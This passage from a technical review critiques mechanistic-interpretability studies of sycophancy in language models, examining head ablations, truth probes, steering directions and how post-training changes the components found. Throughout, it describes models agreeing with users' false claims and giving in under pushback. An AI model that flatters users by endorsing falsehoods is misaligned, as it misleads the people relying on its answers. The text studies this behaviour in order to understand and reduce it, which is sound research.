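The list of 15 heads that most affect the reply to the user shared 10 heads with the corresponding list for isolated statements in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama overlap is smaller but still well above chance, since two random lists of 15 from its 1,024 heads would share 0.22 heads on average, and three or more only about once in a thousand trials. (Pandey's table gives the overlap as 2.8 times chance, but the table's own formula gives about 14 times.) The sharing is therefore real, but the Llama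 result differs from what the first ranking suggested.

Llama is also the largest of the three models and the one tested on the most prompts, with 150 pairs against 30 for each of the others. Its patching effects for all heads correlate at 0.49 across the two tasks, compared with 0.78 in Gemma and 0.93 in Qwen. Llama may be an exception, but no one has repeated this test on a larger model because a full sweep would take too much computing time. For most of the twelve models, the evidence of overlap therefore depends on a score that correlates only moderately with patching (0.41 to 0.61 in the three models where Pandey compared them).

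This result is awkward for any attempt to join the two literatures, since Llama-3.1-8B is also where opinion heads are best documented.

### What happens when the shared heads are removed

When Pandey set the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, the model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. If the shared heads produced sycophancy, agreement should have fallen. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference and not knowledge.

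The rise in agreement is striking, but overall accuracy can stay stable even if the model becomes much worse at rejecting falsehoods. Suppose the test has 100 true and 100 false statements, and the model first judges 60 of the true ones and 78 of the false ones correctly, for an accuracy of 69%. After the ablation it says "true" much more often and gets 92 true statements and 48 false ones right, for an accuracy of 70%. It now accepts 52 of the false statements, up from 22. Separate figures for true and false statements would show whether something like this happened in Gemma.

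The same problem affects the other figure. A model that answers "yes" more often to everything will also agree more with wrong opinions. Counting how often it agrees when the user is right can reveal this. If agreement with right opinions was already near 100%, the ablation has removed the model's ability to tell right opinions from wrong ones. If it was low and rose as much as agreement with wrong opinions, the ablation may have added only a general bias towards "yes".

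Taken at face value, the stable accuracy means that Gemma doesn't need the shared heads to recognise a falsehood in an isolated statement, even though they were supposed to respond to falsehood in both tasks. Their high rank on that task may reflect a copy of the truth signal that the model doesn't use. But the patching and edge results suggest that the heads can influence the judgement, so perhaps another route takes over when they are removed.

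Pandey repeated the ablation in other models and compared it with ablating random heads whose output matrices had the same size. The table shows how far each ablation moved the gap between the logits for agreeing and disagreeing. Positive numbers mean a shift towards agreement.

| Model | Shared heads zeroed | Effect of shared heads | Effect of matched random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
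| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

Removing the shared heads pushed the reply towards agreement in five of the six models, though in Mistral removing random heads had most of the same effect. In Qwen3-8B, removing the shared heads reduced agreement with wrong opinions from 100% to 39%.

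Pandey cites Qwen3-8B as another model whose accuracy survives the ablation, since it scored 50% on isolated statements both before and after. But a model can score 50% by guessing or by answering "true" every time. Because Qwen3-8B was already at chance before the ablation, its unchanged score is not evidence that the ablation left its knowledge intact.

Pandey attributes such differences in sign to how each model behaves before the intervention. Replacing the same heads' outputs with their average, instead of zero, didn't change Qwen's agreement at all, which suggests a more specific explanation. Suppose the heads together add 4 to the logit for agreeing when the user is wrong and 5 when the user is right, and the rest of the model subtracts 2. Qwen then agrees in both cases, by 2 or by 3. If the heads always add their average of 4.5, it still agrees. If they add nothing, it disagrees by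 2. The heads' response to truth is only the difference between 4 and 5, but setting them to zero also removes the much larger amount they add in both cases. On this account, the drop from 100% to 39% is weak evidence about the truth signal.

### Why removing opinion heads has the opposite effect

Ablating opinion heads lowers sycophantic agreement, while ablating the shared heads usually raises it. These findings are compatible if the two sets of heads push in opposite directions. Suppose a user's wrong opinion adds 3 to the gap in favour of agreeing, and the signal that the claim is false subtracts 4, so the model disagrees by 1. Ablating the shared heads removes the falsehood signal, and the model agrees by 3. On a harder question, the falsehood signal might subtract only 2, so the model agrees by 1. Ablating the opinion heads would then make it disagree by 2.

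On this reading, the shared heads in Gemma protect against sycophancy, because removing them makes agreement with false statements far more common. This is hard to reconcile with Pandey's conclusion that the heads that detect a false statement are the ones that drive agreement with it.

Another of Pandey's experiments seems to support the stronger claim. Pandey ablated every attention head, then restored the top shared heads one by one. In Gemma-2-2B, restoring two heads returned agreement with wrong opinions to its normal level of 32% on those prompts. In Phi-4, restoring one head raised agreement from 1% to 41%, although the intact model agreed only about 1% of the time. But without attention, no information about the user's claim can reach the final token. A restored head that contributes to "yes" under these conditions may produce agreement that it would not produce in the intact model.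 When Pandey zeroed the shared heads in an otherwise intact Phi-4, the logits also moved towards agreement.

The two kinds of head may not take part in the same process. In Pandey's prompts the model judges the user's claim, while in the opinion-head experiments it mostly chooses an answer letter. No one has reported ablating both sets on the same prompts. Gemma-2-9B would suit this test because both teams studied it. If the simple account is right, ablating the opinion heads should reduce agreement on "Am I correct?" prompts, ablating the shared heads should increase agreement on multiple-choice questions with a wrong opinion, and ablating both sets should have a weaker effect than ablating either alone.

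### Does the model register the error when it gives in?

The ablation in Gemma mostly provides evidence about prompts on which the model had disagreed with the user. For agreement to rise from 28% to 81%, Gemma must have switched from disagreeing to agreeing on at least 53% of the prompts. Before the ablation, it had apparently detected the error in those prompts and acted on it. Pandey's hypothesis is about the 28% of prompts on which the model agreed from the start, and an ablation that increases agreement can't reveal anything about those.

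Some of that 28% may not be sycophancy. Pandey's prompts don't first test whether the model can answer the question, so it may agree out of ignorance. Gemma misjudged 31% of the isolated statements. If its mistakes were spread evenly over true and false statements, it would accept about 31% of falsehoods without a user, slightly more than the 28% it accepted from users. This comparison is rough because the questions and wording differ, but it leaves very little agreement for an overridden truth signal to explain.

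Pandey also used the logit lens to look for a preference for the correct reply that later layers override. At each layer, Pandey measured how much more strongly the lens favoured the correct reply on prompts where the model resisted than on prompts where it agreed. In Gemma-2-2B, the difference reached 20.1 at layer 19 and fell to 8.9 by the end. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 6.6 to 3.5. Pandey reads the middle peak as a sign that the model computes the right answer and then overrides it.

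A difference between the two groups can't show that. Suppose that at layer 19 the lens favours disagreement by 12 on the prompts where the model resists and agreement by 8 on those where it gives in, a difference of 20. At the last layer the figures are 5 and 4, a difference of 9. The difference peaks in the middle even though the lens favours agreement at both layers on the prompts where the model gives in. If the model had registered the error equally well in both groups, the difference should be small in the middle layers and grow later. In Llama-3.1-70B, the difference is largest at the final layer, not in the middle.

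The best evidence for Pandey's hypothesis comes from Qwen3-8B, which agreed with every wrong opinion in the held-out test. Its heads' outputs still differed when the user was wrong. A linear probe trained on its activations to separate wrong from right opinions also separated false from true statements with an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that, given one of each, the probe rates the false statement as more likely to be false 85% of the time. Since Qwen always agreed, the probe can't have learned to tell the opinions apart by Qwen's reply, so the activations contained information about the error even when the model agreed.

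But Qwen also performed at chance when asked about isolated statements, with no user's opinion in the prompt, even though the same probe succeeded on them. The wording of the test, or its method of reading the answer, may have suited the model badly. Whatever the reason, Qwen doesn't use the truth signal in either task, so the results aren't evidence that social pressure overrides it.

A more direct test would use only questions that a model answers correctly when no opinion is given but gets wrong by agreeing with a user's incorrect opinion. For each prompt containing such an opinion, the shared heads' outputs could be compared with their outputs on true and false statements. If they resembled the outputs on false statements, the model would have detected the error and agreed anyway.

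### Ablation at 70 billion parameters

In larger models, removing the shared heads has much less effect. Pandey replaced the outputs of 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages, and agreement with wrong opinions rose by 3.5 percentage points, which was indistinguishable from the effect of doing the same to random heads. This estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from a 10-point fall to a 17-point rise. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same kind of ablation raised agreement by 3 points.

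Pandey attributes the Llama-3.3-70B result to the low starting rate of 3.5%, arguing that it left little room for change. That would make sense if the ablation were expected to reduce agreement, but in Gemma it increased agreement, and a rate of 3.5% could rise by more than 96 percentage points.

Pandey attributes the Llama-3.1-70B result to redundancy, a reasonable guess given the partial compensation seen in the hydra effect. Comparing the other heads' outputs before and after the ablation would show whether they already carried a copy of the signal or began to compensate only without the shared heads. Removing the next most important heads too would test whether redundancy explains the result.

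A simpler possibility is that Pandey removed too few heads. The length of the list grows only with the square root of the number of heads in the model, so the 13 heads in Gemma-2-2B are 6.3% of its total, while the 57 in Llama-3.1-70B are 1.1%. Removing the same share from Llama would mean removing about 320 heads. The share removed can't fully explain the difference, because ablating 26 of the 1,472 heads in Gemma-2-27B (1.8%) had a clear effect. Still, the comparison between small and large models doesn't separate the effect of redundancy from the effect of removing a smaller share of heads.

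Some of the results don't look like redundancy either. On a separate measure of whether the heads are necessary, ablating the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B had an effect of −20.1%, compared with −3.4% for random heads and +12.9% for the shared heads in Mistral-7B. If other heads had compensated, the effect should have been close to zero. The p-value of 1.0 suggests a one-sided test, which would treat a strong effect in the opposite direction as no effect. The earlier table shows that setting the heads to zero moved Llama-3.3-70B's logits by 4.60 towards agreement.

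Pandey relies instead on interventions that still work at this size. Patching the shared heads restored about 13% of the gap between the two runs in both Llama models, compared with at most 1% for random heads. This is evidence that the shared heads have influence, but Pandey calls them "sufficient", which is too strong when about 87% of the gap remained. The other main intervention removes the sycophancy direction, the average difference between wrong-opinion and right-opinion activations, from the residual stream. Agreement with wrong opinions rose by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B, by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B, and from 10.5% to 100% in Gemma-2-27B. This intervention removes what every component has written in that direction, so it supports a claim about the direction and not about the shared heads.

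If redundancy is the right explanation, the list of 57 heads is one of several valid lists, and a different score or a longer list might pick out other heads with the same information. It would be more accurate to say that the information is available in a certain direction over a range of layers, and that many heads write to it. Removing the signal would then require finding all of its copies or acting on the residual stream, while monitoring it would require only one reliable copy.

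## Experiments that separate truth from agreement

If a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, its reply differs from a good one in both agreement and truth. A probe that picks out such replies may respond to the agreement, the falsehood or both, and so may a highly ranked attention head. To find out which, researchers need replies in which agreement and falsehood occur separately.

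### Four kinds of reply

Vennemeyer and colleagues sort replies by whether the user's claim is true and whether the model agrees with it:

| The user's claim | The model agrees | The model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Australia is Canberra" (true) | genuine agreement | incorrect disagreement |
| "The capital of Australia is Sydney" (false) | sycophantic agreement | correct disagreement |

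Three properties vary in this grid: whether the claim is true, whether the model agrees with it, and whether the reply is true. The reply is true when the model accepts a true claim or rejects a false one, so any two of the properties determine the third. Any two cells therefore differ in exactly two properties, so comparing only two kinds of reply cannot isolate a single property.

The comparisons behind most searches for sycophancy components mix these properties, often along with others:

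| Comparison | Varies together | Stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong opinion that succeeds, against no opinion | presence of an opinion, truth of the answer, answer letter | the question |
| Wrong opinion against right opinion, with the model correct both times | truth of the claim, agreement, "yes" or "no" | truth of the reply |
| Wrong opinion against right opinion, with the model agreeing both times | truth of the claim, truth of the reply | agreement |
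| Yielding to a wrong challenge, against resisting it | agreement, truth of the reply, apologetic wording | truth of the claim |

Chen and colleagues use the first comparison, and their label swap rules out the letter as an explanation. Genadi and colleagues use the last. In their dialogues, the user implies that the model's first answer is wrong, which is false whenever that answer was right.

Pandey compares prompts containing wrong opinions with prompts containing right ones. This comparison measures different things in different models, so it fits either the second or the third row of the table depending on the model. Llama-3.3-70B rejects almost all wrong opinions, so its two groups of prompts differ in whether the model is about to agree. Qwen3-8B accepts every wrong opinion, so agreement doesn't differ between its groups.

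### A probe that learns a mixture

Suppose a model's activations vary along only two directions, one for whether the user's claim is true and one for whether the model agrees with it. The truth coordinate is +1 for a true claim and −1 for a false one, and the agreement coordinate is +3 when the model agrees and −3 when it disagrees. A researcher trains a probe on examples in which the model agrees with every true claim and disagrees with every false one.

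The average activations of these two groups are (1, 3) and (−1, −3). The line between them runs along (1, 3), so a probe in that direction multiplies the first coordinate by 1 and the second by 3:

| Kind of reply | Truth | Agreement | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine agreement (in training data) | +1 | +3 | +10 |
| Correct disagreement (in training data) | −1 | −3 | −10 |
| Sycophantic agreement | −1 | +3 | +8 |
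| Incorrect disagreement | +1 | −3 | −8 |

Agreement accounts for nine tenths of each of the probe's training scores, so the probe scores agreement with the wrong answer, "Sydney", almost as highly as agreement with the correct one, "Canberra". The researcher might still reasonably call it a truth probe, because it gives every true claim in the training data a positive score and every false claim a negative one.

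Using equal amounts of data from all four cells separates truth from agreement. The average over true claims minus the average over false ones is (2, 0), which has no agreement component, and the average over agreeing replies minus the average over disagreeing ones is (0, 6). The fourth cell, where the model rejects a true claim, is hard to fill because a model rarely does this when it knows the answer. Three cells would be enough in this toy example, but not if the model also had a third direction for the truth of its own reply, because genuine and sycophantic agreement would then differ in both the truth of the claim and the truth of the reply.

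### Sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise

Vennemeyer and colleagues used simple questions, such as sums, which country a city is in, and what a Spanish word means. They independently varied whether the user's claim was right and whether the reply praised the user. To avoid finding a direction that only tracks certain words, they included phrases such as "perfectly adequate", which isn't flattering, and "terribly effective", which is.

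The researchers kept a question only if the model knew the answer, meaning that without any claim in the prompt, the correct answer was at least 2.7 times as probable as the runner-up and made up at least 80% of 50 sampled replies. For each behaviour, they averaged the residual stream activations at the end of the replies that showed it, then subtracted the same average for all other replies.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. They then separate until they are nearly perpendicular by layer 25, with a similarity of about 0.07, and partly converge again from layer 30. Praise has a separate direction throughout, with a similarity below 0.2 to both kinds of agreement. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, show the same pattern.

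The early layers contain information about agreement. In layers 5 to 20 of Llama-3.3-70B, a classifier recognised disagreement almost perfectly but labelled 42% of sycophantic agreements as genuine and 51% of genuine agreements as sycophantic. In layers 65 to 80, these error rates fell to about 7% and 6%.

Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the two kinds of agreement separately, rather than through a single overactive agreement feature. The results rule out a model that represents agreement but nothing about truth. However, they don't show that the model has a dedicated representation of sycophancy, because the toy model produces the same geometry from two ordinary components.

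Let the truth coordinate have size $T$ and the agreement coordinate size $A$. With equal numbers in all four cells, the overall average is zero, so each behaviour's direction points from zero towards its own cell. Genuine agreement points along $(T, A)$ and sycophantic agreement along $(-T, A)$. Their cosine similarity is

$$\cos = \frac{A^2 - T^2}{A^2 + T^2}$$

The similarity is 0.99 if the truth signal is 7% as strong as the agreement signal, and 0.07 if it is 93% as strong. The two directions can therefore separate just because the model computes whether the claim is true over the first half of its layers, even if the agreement direction stays the same.

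### Steering one behaviour at a time

Different directions can still affect the same behaviour, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered along each one and measured all three behaviours. The table shows the average change over all layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Steered behaviour | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
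| Qwen3-30B | genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise is controlled separately. The evidence is much weaker for the two kinds of agreement, because the knowledge filter left questions so easy that the unsteered model accepted every true claim and almost no false ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up from near zero and genuine agreement down from 100%.

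A single mechanism controlling both kinds of agreement would pass both tests. Strengthening it would make the model accept false claims, but genuine agreement is already at its maximum and couldn't rise. Weakening it would make the model reject true claims, but sycophantic agreement is already at zero and couldn't fall. Steering each behaviour in the opposite direction, from a starting point where both rates have room to change, would avoid this problem.

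A test on TruthfulQA comes closer to a fair test, since the questions are harder and were not filtered by what the model knew. Without steering, 49.8% of Qwen3-30B's replies were sycophantic agreements and 6.2% were genuine agreements. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered its rate to 45.3% and left genuine agreement almost unchanged at 6.0%. Steering towards genuine agreement raised its rate to 9.1%, while sycophantic agreement rose only to 50.7%. The effects are small, but steering was able to change both rates.

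This result is useful to engineers who want to reduce sycophancy without making the model reject users' correct claims. It is still consistent with a shared agreement signal plus a truth signal. In the toy model, subtracting the sycophantic direction pushes against agreement and towards truth. Both pushes reduce agreement when the claim is false, but they oppose each other when it is true, so genuine agreement barely changes.

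On SYCON-Bench, where a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns, the separation is less consistent. Steering towards sycophantic agreement made Qwen3-30B give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for genuine agreement. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with false claims on the filtered questions, so the researchers must have supplied most of the sycophantic replies used to find the original directions themselves. These directions therefore show how the model represents a sycophantic reply it has read, which could differ from the state that leads it to write one.

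### Truth probes applied to sycophantic replies

If a model has a general signal for "what I'm saying is false", a probe trained on plain facts should detect that signal when the model agrees with a mistake. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, mainly using Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. For example, a true statement about fiction is that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.

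For the sycophancy data, the researchers first asked the model science and mathematics questions to get its own answers. They then asked again, adding a biography that presents the user as an expert, such as a Stanford physics professor, who states a belief about the answer. Each pair contains one prompt where the user names a different answer and the model switches to it, and one where the user names the model's own answer and the model repeats it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't distinguish the two prompts by detecting agreement.

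The factual probes worked well on one another's datasets but barely beat chance on the sycophancy data, with an AUROC of about 0.55 (chance is 0.5). A probe trained on the sycophancy data scored above 0.95, so the activations do distinguish the two cases. Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all their datasets together, and it did well on every one. They conclude that models' truth directions vary in generality, from some that work for almost any kind of statement to some that work for only one.

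The joint probe's success doesn't show that there is one shared truth signal. If factual truth is on the first coordinate and sycophancy on the second, a probe that adds the two will detect both. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this possibility when they discuss why their general direction steers poorly. On factual questions put to Llama-3.1-8B, most of the specialised directions slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers, while the general one reduced it.

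Post-training also seems to affect how well probes transfer to sycophancy. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on all the factual types except ethics, transfer reached 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. In two Qwen models, the difference appeared only with stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small.

Pandey's probes did much better. After training on wrong and right opinions, they separated false from true statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, though only 0.61 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Pandey explains the conflict by arguing that ordinary probes pick up features specific to one task, while differences between averages capture only what the tasks share. But in the appendix, Pandey describes the successful probes as ordinary logistic regressions on the whole residual stream. Pandey also credits identical prompt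 templates, although the question in one task is "Am I correct?" and in the other is whether a statement is true or false.

The grid suggests a simpler explanation, which is that a model could represent the falsehood of "Sydney" while it evaluates the question but no longer represent it in the same way while it writes an agreeing answer. Pandey's probes read the prompt before the model replies, and both tasks involve judging whether a statement in the prompt is true. Ying and colleagues instead read the model's own reply, after it has agreed with the user.

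The format of the replies may also explain some of the failure. The factual probes were trained on full sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France", but the sycophantic replies only name a letter. Testing the factual probes on right and wrong letters, with no expert in the prompt, would show how much of the drop comes from the format.

### Giving in on facts and on opinions

A model can agree or disagree on a matter of taste or politics without saying anything false, so comparing sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions is another way to separate agreement from truth. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) makes this comparison in Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B.

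In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim and the assistant corrects it. In the opinion conversations, the user states a strong view and the assistant stays neutral. In both, the user then pushes back with one of the same ten phrases, and the model under study writes the next reply. GPT-5 labelled each reply as giving in or holding firm, and a human annotator who checked a sample of the labels agreed with 88% of them.

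Probes trained on one kind of conversation transferred well in Gemma but poorly in Llama. The table gives AUROC at the end of the reply.

| Model | Training data | Tested on facts | Tested on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | facts | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gemma-3-12B | opinions | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | facts | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | opinions | 0.70 | 0.92 |

Steering experiments led to the same conclusion. In Gemma, the factual and opinion vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84, and each worked about as well on the other kind of conversation as on its own. In Llama, the similarity was −0.11, and each vector worked better on its own kind of conversation. The factual vector changed the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 points, while the opinion vector changed it by 11. The opinion vector changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while the factual vector changed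 it by 19.

The transfer in Gemma can't depend on a signal that the reply is false, because the opinion conversations have no correct answer. It suggests that Gemma has a common representation of giving in, but the probes read the finished reply, so they may be detecting the words used to give in. Llama might use different mechanisms for facts and opinions, or it might concede a fact in different words from those it uses to endorse a view. A classifier trained only on the text of the replies would help to distinguish differences in wording from differences in mechanism.

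There are two other reasons for caution. GPT-5-mini wrote the assistant's first turn, so a model that abandoned a correction may never have known the fact. And when Baez and colleagues compared ways to reduce sycophancy in Llama, separate vectors for facts and opinions reached minimum sycophancy rates of 9% and 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for one combined vector. But with two vectors the experimenter can adjust two strengths instead of one, which makes a lower minimum easier to find.

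### Shared heads that write different directions

Pandey's experiment on opinions seems to conflict with the Gemma result. It compared agreement with disagreement on contested claims such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". In Gemma-2-2B, 4 of the 15 heads that ranked highly on this task also ranked highly for wrong opinions and for false statements, as did 23 of 34 in Qwen3-8B. Yet the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual one, with a cosine similarity between −0.14 and 0.14 in every model tested.

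A head can rank highly on both tasks without writing the same vector for each, because the ranking uses only the vector's length. Suppose a head's output changes by (3, 0) when a claim is false rather than true, and by (0, 3) when the model agrees rather than disagrees. The head scores 3 on both tasks, but the two vectors are perpendicular. A head in Llama-3.1-8B can write in 128 independent directions, so it can easily use different ones for the two tasks. Conversely, two different heads can write along the same direction.

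Ablating a shared head removes both signals, while removing one direction from the residual stream leaves a perpendicular one intact. Pandey zeroed the heads shared by all three tasks and found no consistent effect on opinions. Gemma-2-2B moved slightly towards agreement, Llama-3.3-70B agreed 6.5 points less often, and two other models showed no clear change.

Pandey reasonably takes the perpendicular directions as evidence against a single truth direction that explains everything the heads do. But the perpendicular directions don't show that giving in about facts differs from giving in about opinions, because Pandey's factual "sycophancy" direction compares wrong claims with right ones, while the opinion direction compares agreement with disagreement. These two should be nearly perpendicular if truth and agreement have separate directions. Baez and colleagues compared giving in with holding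 firm for both facts and opinions, so the high similarity they found in Gemma doesn't contradict Pandey's low one.

Genadi and colleagues compared their direction for yielding to doubt with a truthfulness direction from earlier work, head by head in Gemma-3-4B. The average cosine similarity was −0.22, and about a third of the 32 heads with the best probes were the same for both. A mixture of agreement and truth signals would produce a slightly negative value. The yielding replies are both more deferential and less true than the resisting ones, so their direction should point mostly towards agreement and a little away from truth. In the toy model, a similarity of −0.22 would mean the agreement signal is about four and a half times as strong as the truth signal.

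Steering along the truthfulness direction improved both the model's first answer and its answer after the user's challenge, but left the sycophancy rate unchanged. Genadi and colleagues infer that different mechanisms govern truthfulness and resistance to the user. This is plausible, but the unchanged rate is weak evidence for it because steering also changed which questions count toward the rate.

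For example, a model might answer 50 of 100 questions correctly and then abandon 20 of those answers, a rate of 40%. With truth steering, it might answer the same 50 and another 10 correctly, then abandon 17 of the original 50 answers and 7 of the new ones, where it is less certain. The overall rate is still 40% (24 of 60), even though steering made the model more resistant on the questions it already answered correctly. Comparing the same questions before and after steering would reveal this change.

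### What a small cosine shows

Several of these arguments treat a cosine similarity near zero as a sign that two representations have little in common, which can be badly wrong for probe weights. Ying and colleagues found that probes for definitions and for empirical facts had an ordinary cosine similarity of almost zero, yet the definition probe separated true from false empirical statements with an AUROC of 0.99.

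The ordinary cosine counts every coordinate equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 10 and the second has a standard deviation of 0.1. Two probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) give almost the same scores, because the second coordinate contributes so little, but their cosine similarity is −0.98, which makes them look like opposites.

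Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data, a matrix that records how much the activations vary in each direction:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

In the example, this gives 0.98. Across their datasets, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. They also found several mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false replies in every domain, so even a cosine of zero doesn't mean two directions carry different information.

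Genadi and colleagues report an ordinary cosine of −0.22 between probe weights, so the problem applies directly to their result. The other comparisons use differences between averages, which are less likely to contain large weights on coordinates that barely vary. Transfer tests are more informative in either case, because they measure whether one direction can be used in place of the other.

### When giving in is reasonable

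All these experiments use an answer key to decide whether agreement is sycophantic. But an uncertain model should sometimes change its answer when a knowledgeable person disagrees, even though the new answer will sometimes be wrong. Checking the new answer against the key therefore doesn't establish whether the change was reasonable given the information the model had.

Take a multiple-choice question that barely passes the knowledge filter of Vennemeyer and colleagues. The model gives 80% to the correct answer, A, and 20% to B. The user is right 80% of the time on such questions and otherwise picks one of the three wrong choices at random. If the user says B, Bayes' rule gives

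$$P(B \mid \text{user says } B) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2/3} = 0.75$$

The model should now answer B, although scoring against the key will count this as sycophantic. If it had started with 99% on A, A would still have a probability of 89% after the user's remark, so switching would be a mistake. A stricter filter therefore makes it less likely that a reasonable change counts as sycophancy. For arithmetic such as 18 − 12, almost no user could be reliable enough to justify a switch.

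A user's doubt alone is weaker evidence, because it doesn't favour any particular alternative. Suppose a model is 70% confident and users question wrong answers three times as often as right ones. After "Are you sure?", its confidence should fall to 44%. If the other 56% is spread evenly over three choices, each gets about 19%, so the original answer is still the best one. A reasonable model would admit some doubt and keep its answer.

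Llama-3.3-70B shows some of the behaviour this account predicts. Ying and colleagues found that it switched to the expert's answer on only 8.5% of questions, and that it switched less often when its first answer was correct or when it had been more confident. But a purely social tendency to agree would also change the model's answer more easily when its preference was weak, so this pattern doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

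Ying and colleagues call the switched answers lies because they contradict the answers the model gave before it saw the expert's statement. But the statement may have changed which answer the model represents as true. In that case, a truth probe should find no lie to detect, which would explain an AUROC near chance. The probe trained on sycophancy could still succeed by detecting that the expert's answer differs from the one the question points to, regardless of which answer the model now represents as true.

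An experimenter could separate persuasion from deference by keeping the evidence the same and changing only who holds the opinion. A professor's view is equally informative whether the professor is the user or someone the user quotes. Wang and colleagues found that models agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe", which suggests that at least some of the agreement is deference to the user. Repeating that comparison with matched credentials, while recording the activity of the opinion heads, would show whether those heads respond to the source's reliability or to whether the opinion is the user's own.

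## How training changes the components found

Most of the components described so far were found in chat models. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into a chat model. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example replies and continues with preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. Many researchers blame preference training for sycophancy, because people often prefer replies that agree with them. If post-training creates the opinion heads, different training data might prevent them from forming, but if the base model already has them, they probably also serve another function.

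### The same head before and after post-training

Chen and colleagues repeated their patching experiment on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same architecture and tokenizer as the post-trained version. The two can be compared head by head because post-training started from the base model's weights and adjusted them, so head 5 of layer 13, for example, corresponds to the same head in the other version. Two models trained separately could use differently numbered heads for the same job, even with the same architecture, because the order of heads within a layer is largely arbitrary.

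The two models' prompts also need to match. The base model has no chat format and hasn't learned that "I" means a user and "you" means the model. If it were given plain text while the chat model was given "I believe the answer is (B)", a difference between their heads might come from the wording. Chen and colleagues therefore inserted the bare assertion "The answer is (B)." before the final "The answer is (" in both models' prompts. The prompts still differed in that the chat model received its usual template.

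| | Early heads | Late heads |
|---|---|---|
| Shared among the ten strongest | 7 | 9 |
| Correlation between the two versions | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Slope, chat model's effects against base model's | 1.33 | 1.01 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, base model | 0.051 | 0.117 |
| Average effect of the ten strongest, chat model | 0.116 | 0.118 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that post-training barely changes answer retrieval and amplifies the heads that carry a stated opinion. The ten early heads were picked because they were the strongest in the chat model, so chance may have inflated their scores there. But chance can't be the whole explanation, because the early heads' effects vary about twice as much in the chat model. This ratio of standard deviations is the regression slope divided by the correlation (1.33 / 0.68 ≈ 2), and it doesn't depend on picking the top ten.

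It is less certain that the heads write a stronger signal, because the normalised score measures a head's share of the opinion's total effect. Suppose an opinion moves the gap between two logits by 10 in the base model and by 5 in the chat model, and patching one head undoes 0.5 in each. The head's score doubles from 0.05 to 0.10 although its own effect hasn't changed. Reporting the unnormalised gaps would show whether the heads' own effects grew.

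The base model is also trained to predict text rather than to please users. A document that says "The answer is (B)" and then begins the same sentence again will most likely continue with B. The seven shared heads may simply carry forward an answer stated earlier in the text, which is useful for predicting almost any document. This would fit Shapira and colleagues' finding that the weights behind sycophancy overlap with those behind other uses of the prompt.

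### Less sycophancy with the same shared heads

Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B, two chat models that Meta made from the same base weights with different post-training. The shared heads are those that rank highly for both a user's false claim and an isolated false statement.

| | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong opinions | 39% | 3.5% |
| Shared heads among the top 72 | 57 | 51 |
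| Rise in agreement after removing the sycophancy direction | 10.5 points | 27 points |

Pandey concludes that the newer training masks the circuit without removing it. The counts of 57 and 51 are weak evidence for this, because each comes from comparing two tasks within one model. Pandey doesn't report how many heads appear on both models' lists, which would show whether the same heads persisted.

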